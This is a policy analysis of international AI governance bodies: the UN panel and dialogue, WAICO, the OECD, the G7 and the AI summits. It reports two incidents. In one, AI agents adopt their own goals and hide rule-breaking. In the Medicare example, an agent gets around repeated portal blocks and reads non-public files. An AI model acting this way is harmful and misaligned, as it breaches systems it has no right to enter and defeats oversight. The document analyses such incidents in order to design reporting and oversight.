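The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgment. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men to the General Assembly.

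The Assembly usually makes appointments like this without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. Members approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a large state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained, and more than seventy members did not vote.

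The wide margin in the Assembly does not measure influence over AI. The panel later reported that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. China voted with the majority and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

#### What it has published

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

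One of the report's main points is that governments need evidence to regulate well, yet those that wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to prevent harm. The panel estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. Their briefing also cites a critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, who argue that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

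The panel can also publish shorter briefs, which may prove more useful than the yearly report. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach appeared on 21 September, within months of the event. The panel found that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more troubling finding was that current training methods can also lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty about one as a sign of safety.

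Another brief, on capacity-building, followed on 22 November. The panel reported that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It also said that it is valuable for countries to test systems in their own languages, because this can show where the systems fail or are unsafe. The panel plans further briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different forms of regulation work.

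#### What it cannot do

The panel's only power on the ladder is to assess. Its job is to summarise existing research, so it depends on what companies and academics choose to publish. It cannot demand a company's test results or ask to examine a model. If a developer keeps a dangerous finding to itself, the panel has no way to find out.

Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the AI panel's findings, whereas governments edit the climate panel's key text. This makes the AI panel faster and protects its scientists from political editing. But no government has endorsed its conclusions, so a minister who dislikes them can openly disagree.

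### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to every UN member and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel presents its report there. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. *FAQ* states that the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body".

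Before the first session, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for a UN lead on AI and for a Dialogue that results in action. The ITU had already held its own AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva in July 2025, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) offers the resulting "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" as material for the UN's meeting.

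#### Geneva, July 2026

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, fewer than the 193 Guterres spoke of as taking part but far more than any AI summit outside the UN has drawn. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

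Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, since all of UNESCO's members had adopted its AI ethics recommendation in 2021. He presumably meant the smaller meetings where rich countries and companies discuss AI policy, and his point is fair for those meetings.

During the preparations, contributors disagreed about what the Dialogue is for. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An agency that only did inspections would therefore give many governments little of what they say they want most.

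The United States, which had voted against the panel in February, took part in the July meeting at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. US participation suggests that the government has not entirely ruled out further engagement.

The session produced no agreement that governments had negotiated. Its formal outcome is the co-chairs' summary, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

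- AI has great promise, if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these statements, and none of them obliges a government to do anything. Guterres used the occasion to propose something more specific, a voluntary pledge by companies to test any system that children can access, with independent oversight.

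Experts who discussed the session at a closed meeting later that month were mildly positive. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of developing countries to shape the global debate, while others found it abstract. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks.

#### New York, May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The 2025 resolution requires them, unlike their predecessors, to consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is the closest thing to a negotiation on AI that the UN has scheduled, and the understandings will feed into the review of the Compact.

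No session of the Dialogue after 2027 is certain. The resolution provides for a yearly meeting, but it sets locations only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the Dialogue's future to the review. The panel is slightly more secure because its members' terms run until February 2029.

### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres went further than the Dialogue had. At an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, he asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also announced a joint call from the summit, which asked states only to "begin discussions". A government that wants to move slowly can say it is answering the joint call.

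According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework should include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models
- support so that every country can apply all this.

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies also had to be held accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

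The list covers most of the ladder. Testing methods and safeguards are standards, incident reports would be monitoring, and independent evaluation of models would amount to verification. No UN body currently monitors or verifies frontier AI, and Guterres did not say in his reported remarks which one should start. States could give the work to a new agency, an existing body or a network of national institutes.

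The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, had more concrete demands. She agreed that a small state should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. A country could write Mottley's conditions into its own purchasing rules without waiting for the UN, although a small country has limited power to make a large company accept them.

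States could feasibly produce a framework by November 2027 in the form of a declaration or a General Assembly resolution, and they could start in the consultations before the New York session. A treaty with inspectors is not realistic in that time, because states needed eleven months just to agree on the rules for a panel and a yearly meeting. The Secretary-General can propose a negotiation, but only the member states can open one. A report by the news agency AFP, carried by The Express Tribune, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete.

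### The budget and the succession

The UN's finances leave it poorly placed to take on more work. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, down from $3.7 billion the year before. Members owed it a record of nearly $1.6 billion at the end of 2025. The United States, which is supposed to pay 22% of the budget, owed most of that. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July. The UN's financial rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit members with unspent money at the end of a budget period, even if some of that money never arrived.

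This directly affects the AI bodies, which have little or no dedicated budget and draw their support staff from the digital technologies office, the ITU and UNESCO. That arrangement can support a panel of 40 experts who summarise research, but it could not support testing frontier models, which needs expensive computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. A specialised agency or a related organisation would have its own budget, which is an argument for a separate body, but it would collect its dues from the same governments.

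The only real penalty for late payment is that a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two full years of contributions. This matters little to a state with a veto in the Security Council.

It is also unclear who will lead the UN after Guterres leaves on 31 December. The Security Council recommends a candidate, whom the General Assembly then appoints. A candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. The Council held its tenth secret straw poll on 30 November, and again no candidate met both conditions, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

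| Candidate | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica), UN trade chief | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates), diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana), UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina), head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Four days later the UN still had not said what would happen on 1 January if no one had been appointed. Some diplomats expected one of the under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker. The preparations for New York do not depend on the outcome, since the Dialogue's co-chairs already have their mandate from the General Assembly. The framework and the global fund are more at risk, because Guterres himself proposed both and a caretaker would have little authority to press governments for either.

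## Taking stock: clubs, summits and organisations outside the United Nations

Every state can join the UN's discussions, but governments do much of their practical work on AI in smaller groups that choose whom to admit. In 2024 the Advisory Body found that the G7 countries had taken part in all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had taken part in none. China has made this gap its main argument for a new organisation.

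### WAICO, the first treaty organisation for AI

#### From proposal to signature

The Chinese government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, the government was responding to calls from the "Global South" (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) for help in closing the technology gap. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan that autumn at a summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, after President Trump had flown home. Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025) notes that the United States had rejected international regulation of AI.

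On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres present. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had formally announced before then that it would join. It lists the signatories as China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries. The Asian signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and the African ones include Ethiopia and Cameroon (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

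Eight more states signed at the end of July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

No G7 or EU country signed in July. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of those delegations had not signed either. Two of the founders, Brazil and Serbia, also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which rich democracies started, so the founders are not simply a bloc opposed to the West.

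#### What the agreement provides

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is therefore outside the UN system, although its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. A July 2026 report by the state broadcaster CCTV mentions only plans to explore cooperation with the UN.

According to CCTV, the text covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, organs, decision-making and membership. Neither CCTV nor the foreign ministry explains what the organs are, how members vote, who pays, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. These details matter to a government considering joining. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, for example, which China also founded, China holds about a quarter of the votes and can block decisions that require a three-quarters majority. CCTV says WAICO's members will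 follow the principle of sovereign equality, which suggests one vote each or consensus. Even then, a host that supplied most of the money would have more influence than its single vote would give it.

CCTV lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage shared open-source projects. The third is to support the UN's role in AI governance, including the Global Digital Compact.

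*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, puts more weight on technical work. It lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

WAICO's emphasis seems to have changed since 2025, when Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported, citing the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu, that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Training and business links now come first, which is probably easier for governments to accept.

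#### The powers it lacks

WAICO can convene governments and may set standards. No published account describes any power to demand reports from AI developers, test a model, enter a data centre or penalise anyone. CCTV says joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints on governments' AI development or affect their cooperation with non-members.

A country could sensibly join WAICO for the training, but it would not learn from membership what a Chinese company was building, let alone an American one. WAICO is based on a treaty between states, as an inspectorate would need to be, but it has none of an inspectorate's powers.

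#### Ratifications so far

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification of the agreement on 6 November 2026. Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin then signed an order accepting it, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. Under the order, Russia's foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government, so China evidently keeps the official record of who has joined, a job the UN does for many large treaties.

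Only two of the 38 founding members, China and Russia, appear to have completed this step. On 9 November the foreign ministry was still speaking of preparations for the organisation, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. News reports that WAICO was "formally established" in July are therefore premature if that means a working body with staff.

It may open quickly, though. China also led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation, which settles disputes between states. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in May 2025, and it opened in Hong Kong that October.

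#### China's account and the critics' account

Xi presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries that want a share in AI and a say in its rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes support from President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and from Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. Guests at a ceremony tend to praise the host's project, and Guterres's remark gives WAICO no standing at the UN. He also argued that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that argument is the strongest part of China's case.

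Xi also pledged that, over five years, China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, open cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use its weather-warning system. These pledges are China's own and are not part of WAICO's budget. If China divided the training places evenly among 130 developing countries, each would get about 38, or fewer than eight a year. That could help a small ministry considerably, but it would do little to relieve a national shortage of engineers.

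Critics see the organisation as a Chinese bid for influence. Outlook Business described the original plan as a test of whether China could turn its economic weight into lasting power over the rules for AI. Three days before China's proposal, the US government published an AI strategy complaining that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A body in Shanghai that harmonises standards and introduces buyers to suppliers could help them do so. Officials who train on Chinese systems may also later buy them.

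The critics' concern is plausible, but WAICO has not yet adopted a standard that anyone could check for bias. Its members also have few similar offers elsewhere, since the UN's global fund for AI has not opened. WAICO's voting rules and first budget will be better evidence of China's intentions than speeches from either side.

### The OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, the first that a group of governments had agreed on. Under the principles, AI systems should respect human rights, work safely and be transparent enough for people to challenge a result, and the people who build and run the systems should be accountable. The OECD revised the text in 2024 to account for general-purpose models. Nearly fifty governments have endorsed it, including non-members such as Brazil and Egypt.

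The OECD's AI principles are not legally binding. Governments describe what they have done to apply them, and the OECD compares the answers, but nobody examines the AI systems themselves. The principles have mainly influenced how others write rules. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. In June 2019 the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, so China, which belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, has accepted much of their content.

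The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a more ambitious proposal, made by France and Canada in 2018, for an international panel on AI partly inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The French government's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for discussion, would have committed members to making the panel "a global point of reference" for research on AI. The United States resisted at first because it feared heavy regulation. The proposed panel became a partnership, which started in June 2020 with fifteen members, including the United States.

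Experts at the Global Partnership on AI produced reports and small practical projects, supported by centres in Montreal and Paris, but the partnership never became the point of reference its founders wanted. In July 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's, and the combined partnership had 44 members. The UN's Scientific Panel now has a similar task, with the advantage that the whole General Assembly appoints it.

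Principles that apply to every use of AI also leave many questions for specialists to settle. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) considers the approaches of the OECD, the UN, the World Trade Organization and NATO, and proposes building international cooperation field by field.

### The G7's Hiroshima process

The G7 started work on advanced AI in Hiroshima in May 2023. That October it published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. The code asks companies to test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft. More than fifty countries have since joined a "friends" group supporting this work, though only the G7 members and the EU negotiated the code.

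The code is not legally binding, but since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting system for it, which makes it slightly more than a statement of intent. Companies fill in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

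This is a weak form of monitoring. Because companies answer the same questions, a reader can see that one uses outside testers and another does not. However, taking part is voluntary, companies decide how much detail to give, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, so a developer with poor safety practices can write a vague report or none at all. An agency could take over the questionnaire fairly cheaply, but it would need stronger powers to get complete and truthful answers.

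### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. China and the United States both signed, which remains the summit's main achievement. Governments at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

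At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the most specific promises of the series. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They were supposed to publish their policies before the next summit, in February 2025, but several missed the deadline without penalty. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

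The next summit, in Paris, focused more on investment and access than on safety. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. As the summits grew, governments found broader wording that more of them could sign. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, but it dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and committed them to very little.

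The summit declarations are all non-binding, and no permanent secretariat records whether governments and companies keep their promises. Each host chooses a new theme and pays for the event. Switzerland is due to host in 2027. The format lets a host raise a subject quickly, as Britain did within months of deciding to hold a summit, but is poorly suited to following anything up.

### The network of national AI safety institutes

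The most technical work outside AI companies happens in national institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and study ways to make them safer. Leading developers have given both institutes access to models before release under voluntary agreements.

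Ten members launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In joint exercises, the network's institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents.

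An agency would need this kind of work to verify safety claims, because inspectorates that measure the same model differently cannot enforce a common limit. But the network has no treaty, and it can neither compel a company to provide a model nor block a release when a test goes badly.

The network also depends on its members' priorities. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network also changed its name in December 2025, to one that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The testing continued, with Britain as coordinator. The British institute has had about £66 million a year, far more than most of the others, so a few members are likely to do most of the difficult testing.

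### The agreements of autumn 2026

Governments launched four further initiatives between late September and the end of November 2026. None of them creates an organisation.

On 25 September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. They had held formal talks on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. The channel may be more useful than another round of talks, because if an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack.

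However, a channel only works if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel also gives neither side a way to check what the other reports, and it excludes other countries, even those affected by the incident.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" leave a company free to decide that no outside test is needed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

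The Bridgetown Call to Action of 23 November is the joint call that Guterres announced alongside his own request for a framework. It has the widest intended reach of the four and is the least demanding.

Britain's Manchester Compact is still a plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the prime minister's office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so any one of these governments could insist on weaker wording about independent checks.

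AI incidents come up in the US–China channel, the Paris Call and the plans for Manchester, and Guterres asked for more openness about them in Bridgetown. Governments seem more willing to report accidents than to accept inspections, perhaps because an alert reveals less about a model and immediately helps the country that receives it. They will still need to agree on what counts as an incident and whom to tell. They could use the common format for incident reports that the OECD published in 2025 without a new treaty.

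### The bodies compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Body or initiative | Members | Legal force | Verification | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Treaty; China and Russia have approved it | None announced | No figure in the official accounts |
| OECD AI principles | Nearly 50 governments | Soft law | None; governments report on themselves | Part of the OECD's budget |
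| Global Partnership on AI | 44 at the 2024 merger | No binding duties | None | OECD funds and members' contributions |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 and EU, with over 50 supporting countries | Voluntary code for companies | None; the OECD publishes companies' answers | No separate fund; the OECD runs the reporting |
| AI summits | Varies; 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, over 80 countries at New Delhi | Non-binding declarations and company pledges | None | Each host pays |
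| Network of AI institutes | 9 countries and the EU at its launch | No treaty | Tests on models, mostly with companies' consent | Each government funds its own institute |
| US–China dialogue and channel | 2 countries | Political agreement | None announced | No separate fund announced |
| Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None announced |
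| Bridgetown Call to Action | Addressed to all UN members | Non-binding | None | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 | Not yet negotiated | Independent checks proposed | Not yet settled |

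## Deciding whether a new agency is needed and what it should do

No global organisation can examine a frontier model without its developer's consent. In the EU market, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand access to general-purpose models and to fine providers that refuse. The lack of a global equivalent is a gap, but it does not follow that a new agency could fill it or that states should create one.

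Many proposals start from an existing institution and work backwards. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) advises readers not to dwell on which precedent fits best, and to ask first which functions AI governance needs. A designer can follow that advice in four steps:

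1. Name the problem, and say why one government cannot solve it alone.
2. Work out what somebody would have to do about it. That is the function.
3. Ask whether an existing body could do this, perhaps with more money or a wider mandate.
4. Ask for new powers only for whatever remains, and choose the weakest power that would work.

The inquiry can stop early. The woman who lost her housing benefit needs a national court more than an international inspectorate, so her case ends at step 3. But no global body has the power to look for a dangerous training run that a developer has hidden, so in that case the designer must continue to step 4.

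### The functions to choose from

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Legal Priorities Project, sorts 47 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, each with its own function. The table's last column shows who does some of this work for AI as of December 2026.

| Function | Problem it suits | Example outside AI | Who does some of it for AI |
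|---|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Governments disagree about the facts | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel |
| Build political consensus and set norms | Governments disagree about what is acceptable | UN climate conferences | Global Dialogue, OECD |
| Coordinate policy and regulation | National rules clash | ICAO | OECD, standards bodies |
| Enforce standards or restrictions | Someone gains by breaking an agreed limit | IAEA safeguards | The EU, for its own market |
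| Stabilise and respond to emergencies | Harm crosses borders faster than governments can react | World Health Organization | The US–China channel, for two countries |
| Do joint research | The work is too costly or unprofitable for one country | CERN | Network of AI institutes, for testing |
| Distribute benefits and access | Some countries cannot afford the technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | WAICO, UN capacity network |

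Lewis Ho and colleagues, writing in the same year, describe a narrower range of models: a commission to assess frontier AI, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to widen access to the technology, and a joint project on safety research. None of the four is mainly for emergency response. Maas and Villalobos list only two proposals for emergency response, compared with more than a dozen for enforcement.

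Some functions conflict. Inspectors have to keep companies' secrets, while scientists want to publish. An agency that gives more countries access to frontier AI may also spread dangerous abilities, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who wants several functions therefore has to decide whether to put them in the same organisation.

### A worked example: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers told an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then tried a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked it repeatedly, but according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent got around the blocks, read public and non-public files and wrote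 files to the server. Investigators found no sign that it had reached anyone's personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
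| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

A foreign company's agent broke into a government computer, and the government apparently did not notice. Australia could not have solved this alone, because OpenAI held the records.

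**The function.** Somebody had to tell the right people in Australia quickly. This is emergency response, in its simplest form.

No existing body had this job. The US–China channel covers only those two countries, the OECD's format for incident reports is voluntary, and the UN's Global Dialogue meets once a year. Australia is now building its own system. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations. It also plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*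 (2026).

A national law may be enough for Australia, whose market is large enough to matter to OpenAI. A small island state has much less leverage. And if every country writes its own law, a developer whose agent breaks into servers in thirty countries will have to fill in thirty different forms, each with its own deadline.

A treaty on nuclear accidents offers a model for creating new powers. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge it until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radiation. Governments drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer, adopted it in September and brought it into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

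The convention covers accidents that could send a significant amount of radiation across a border, including accidents at private companies. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and say what happened, when and where. Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours. The IAEA passes messages on, but the convention gives it no right to inspect the site and sets no penalty for failing to report an accident.

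How much a similar rule for AI would have helped Australia depends on which part of the delay it would have shortened. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach for 92 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the news took nine more to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

If developers had been required to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A contact point staffed at night would also have saved most of the nine days. Neither measure would have shortened the first 54 days, which were the largest part of the delay. To do that, governments would have to make developers check promptly what their agents have been doing on the internet.

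The minimum power that would have helped is therefore quite small. States would promise to make their developers look for such breaches and report them by a deadline. An international office would keep the list of contact points, agree a common form and forward the reports. This is a limited kind of monitoring on the ladder of powers. The office would need some staff on shifts but no inspectors, and an existing organisation such as the ITU could house it. Developers should be able to write to the affected country directly, since sending reports through Washington first would lose time.

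This arrangement depends on honesty. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied responsibility and no state sent a notification, although the amounts outside Russia were so small that the convention may not have required one. European countries had instruments to detect the release, but a country whose server an AI agent has entered may have nothing comparable. A developer that wanted to hide a breach could therefore probably do so unless somebody had the power to verify its records.

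A legal duty does not guarantee prompt reporting either. Services Australia has to report serious data breaches to a regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 such reports over seven years, which found that the agency sent 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the breach.

### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

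The UN's instructions to the Advisory Body invited it to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new agency. It decided not to recommend one. It had found three kinds of gap in the existing arrangements:

- **Representation.** The 118 countries outside all the non-UN initiatives it examined included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.
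- **Coordination.** UN and related organisations had issued 29 documents on AI in particular fields, none of them binding. Technical bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024 without agreeing on what "fairness" or "safety" means.
- **Implementation.** Governments and companies made commitments, but compliance was often voluntary.

An inspectorate would not address the first two gaps, which require wider membership and better coordination. It could help with the third, but the Advisory Body gave several reasons for not recommending one. Monitoring, verification and enforcement require treaty obligations, and none existed. Nobody had made the case for an agency with these powers during its consultations, although some participants asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". Governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. The Advisory Body also wanted proposals that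 the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

The point about treaty obligations is correct, but states can create the rules and the organisation together, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which both banned the weapons and founded the inspectorate. The other reasons are about the politics of 2024, which could change even if the technology did not. The report also records a majority view, from a group that included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside officials, academics and campaigners.

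The Advisory Body did sketch what an agency might do if states later wanted one:

- develop standards and norms for AI safety
- monitor systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law
- receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse
- verify that states keep their obligations
- coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm
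- promote cooperation on peaceful uses.

These range from writing guidance to something close to policing, so a government that supports "the agency in the UN report" could mean any of them. For now, the group suggested only that governments could voluntarily share information about incidents at the policy dialogue, which it wanted to meet twice a year. Meetings on that schedule can help countries learn from a breach, but they are too infrequent to warn anyone in time.

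### Have events met its conditions?

The Advisory Body named three developments as examples of thresholds that might justify a stronger institution, but it gave no procedure for deciding whether one had been crossed.

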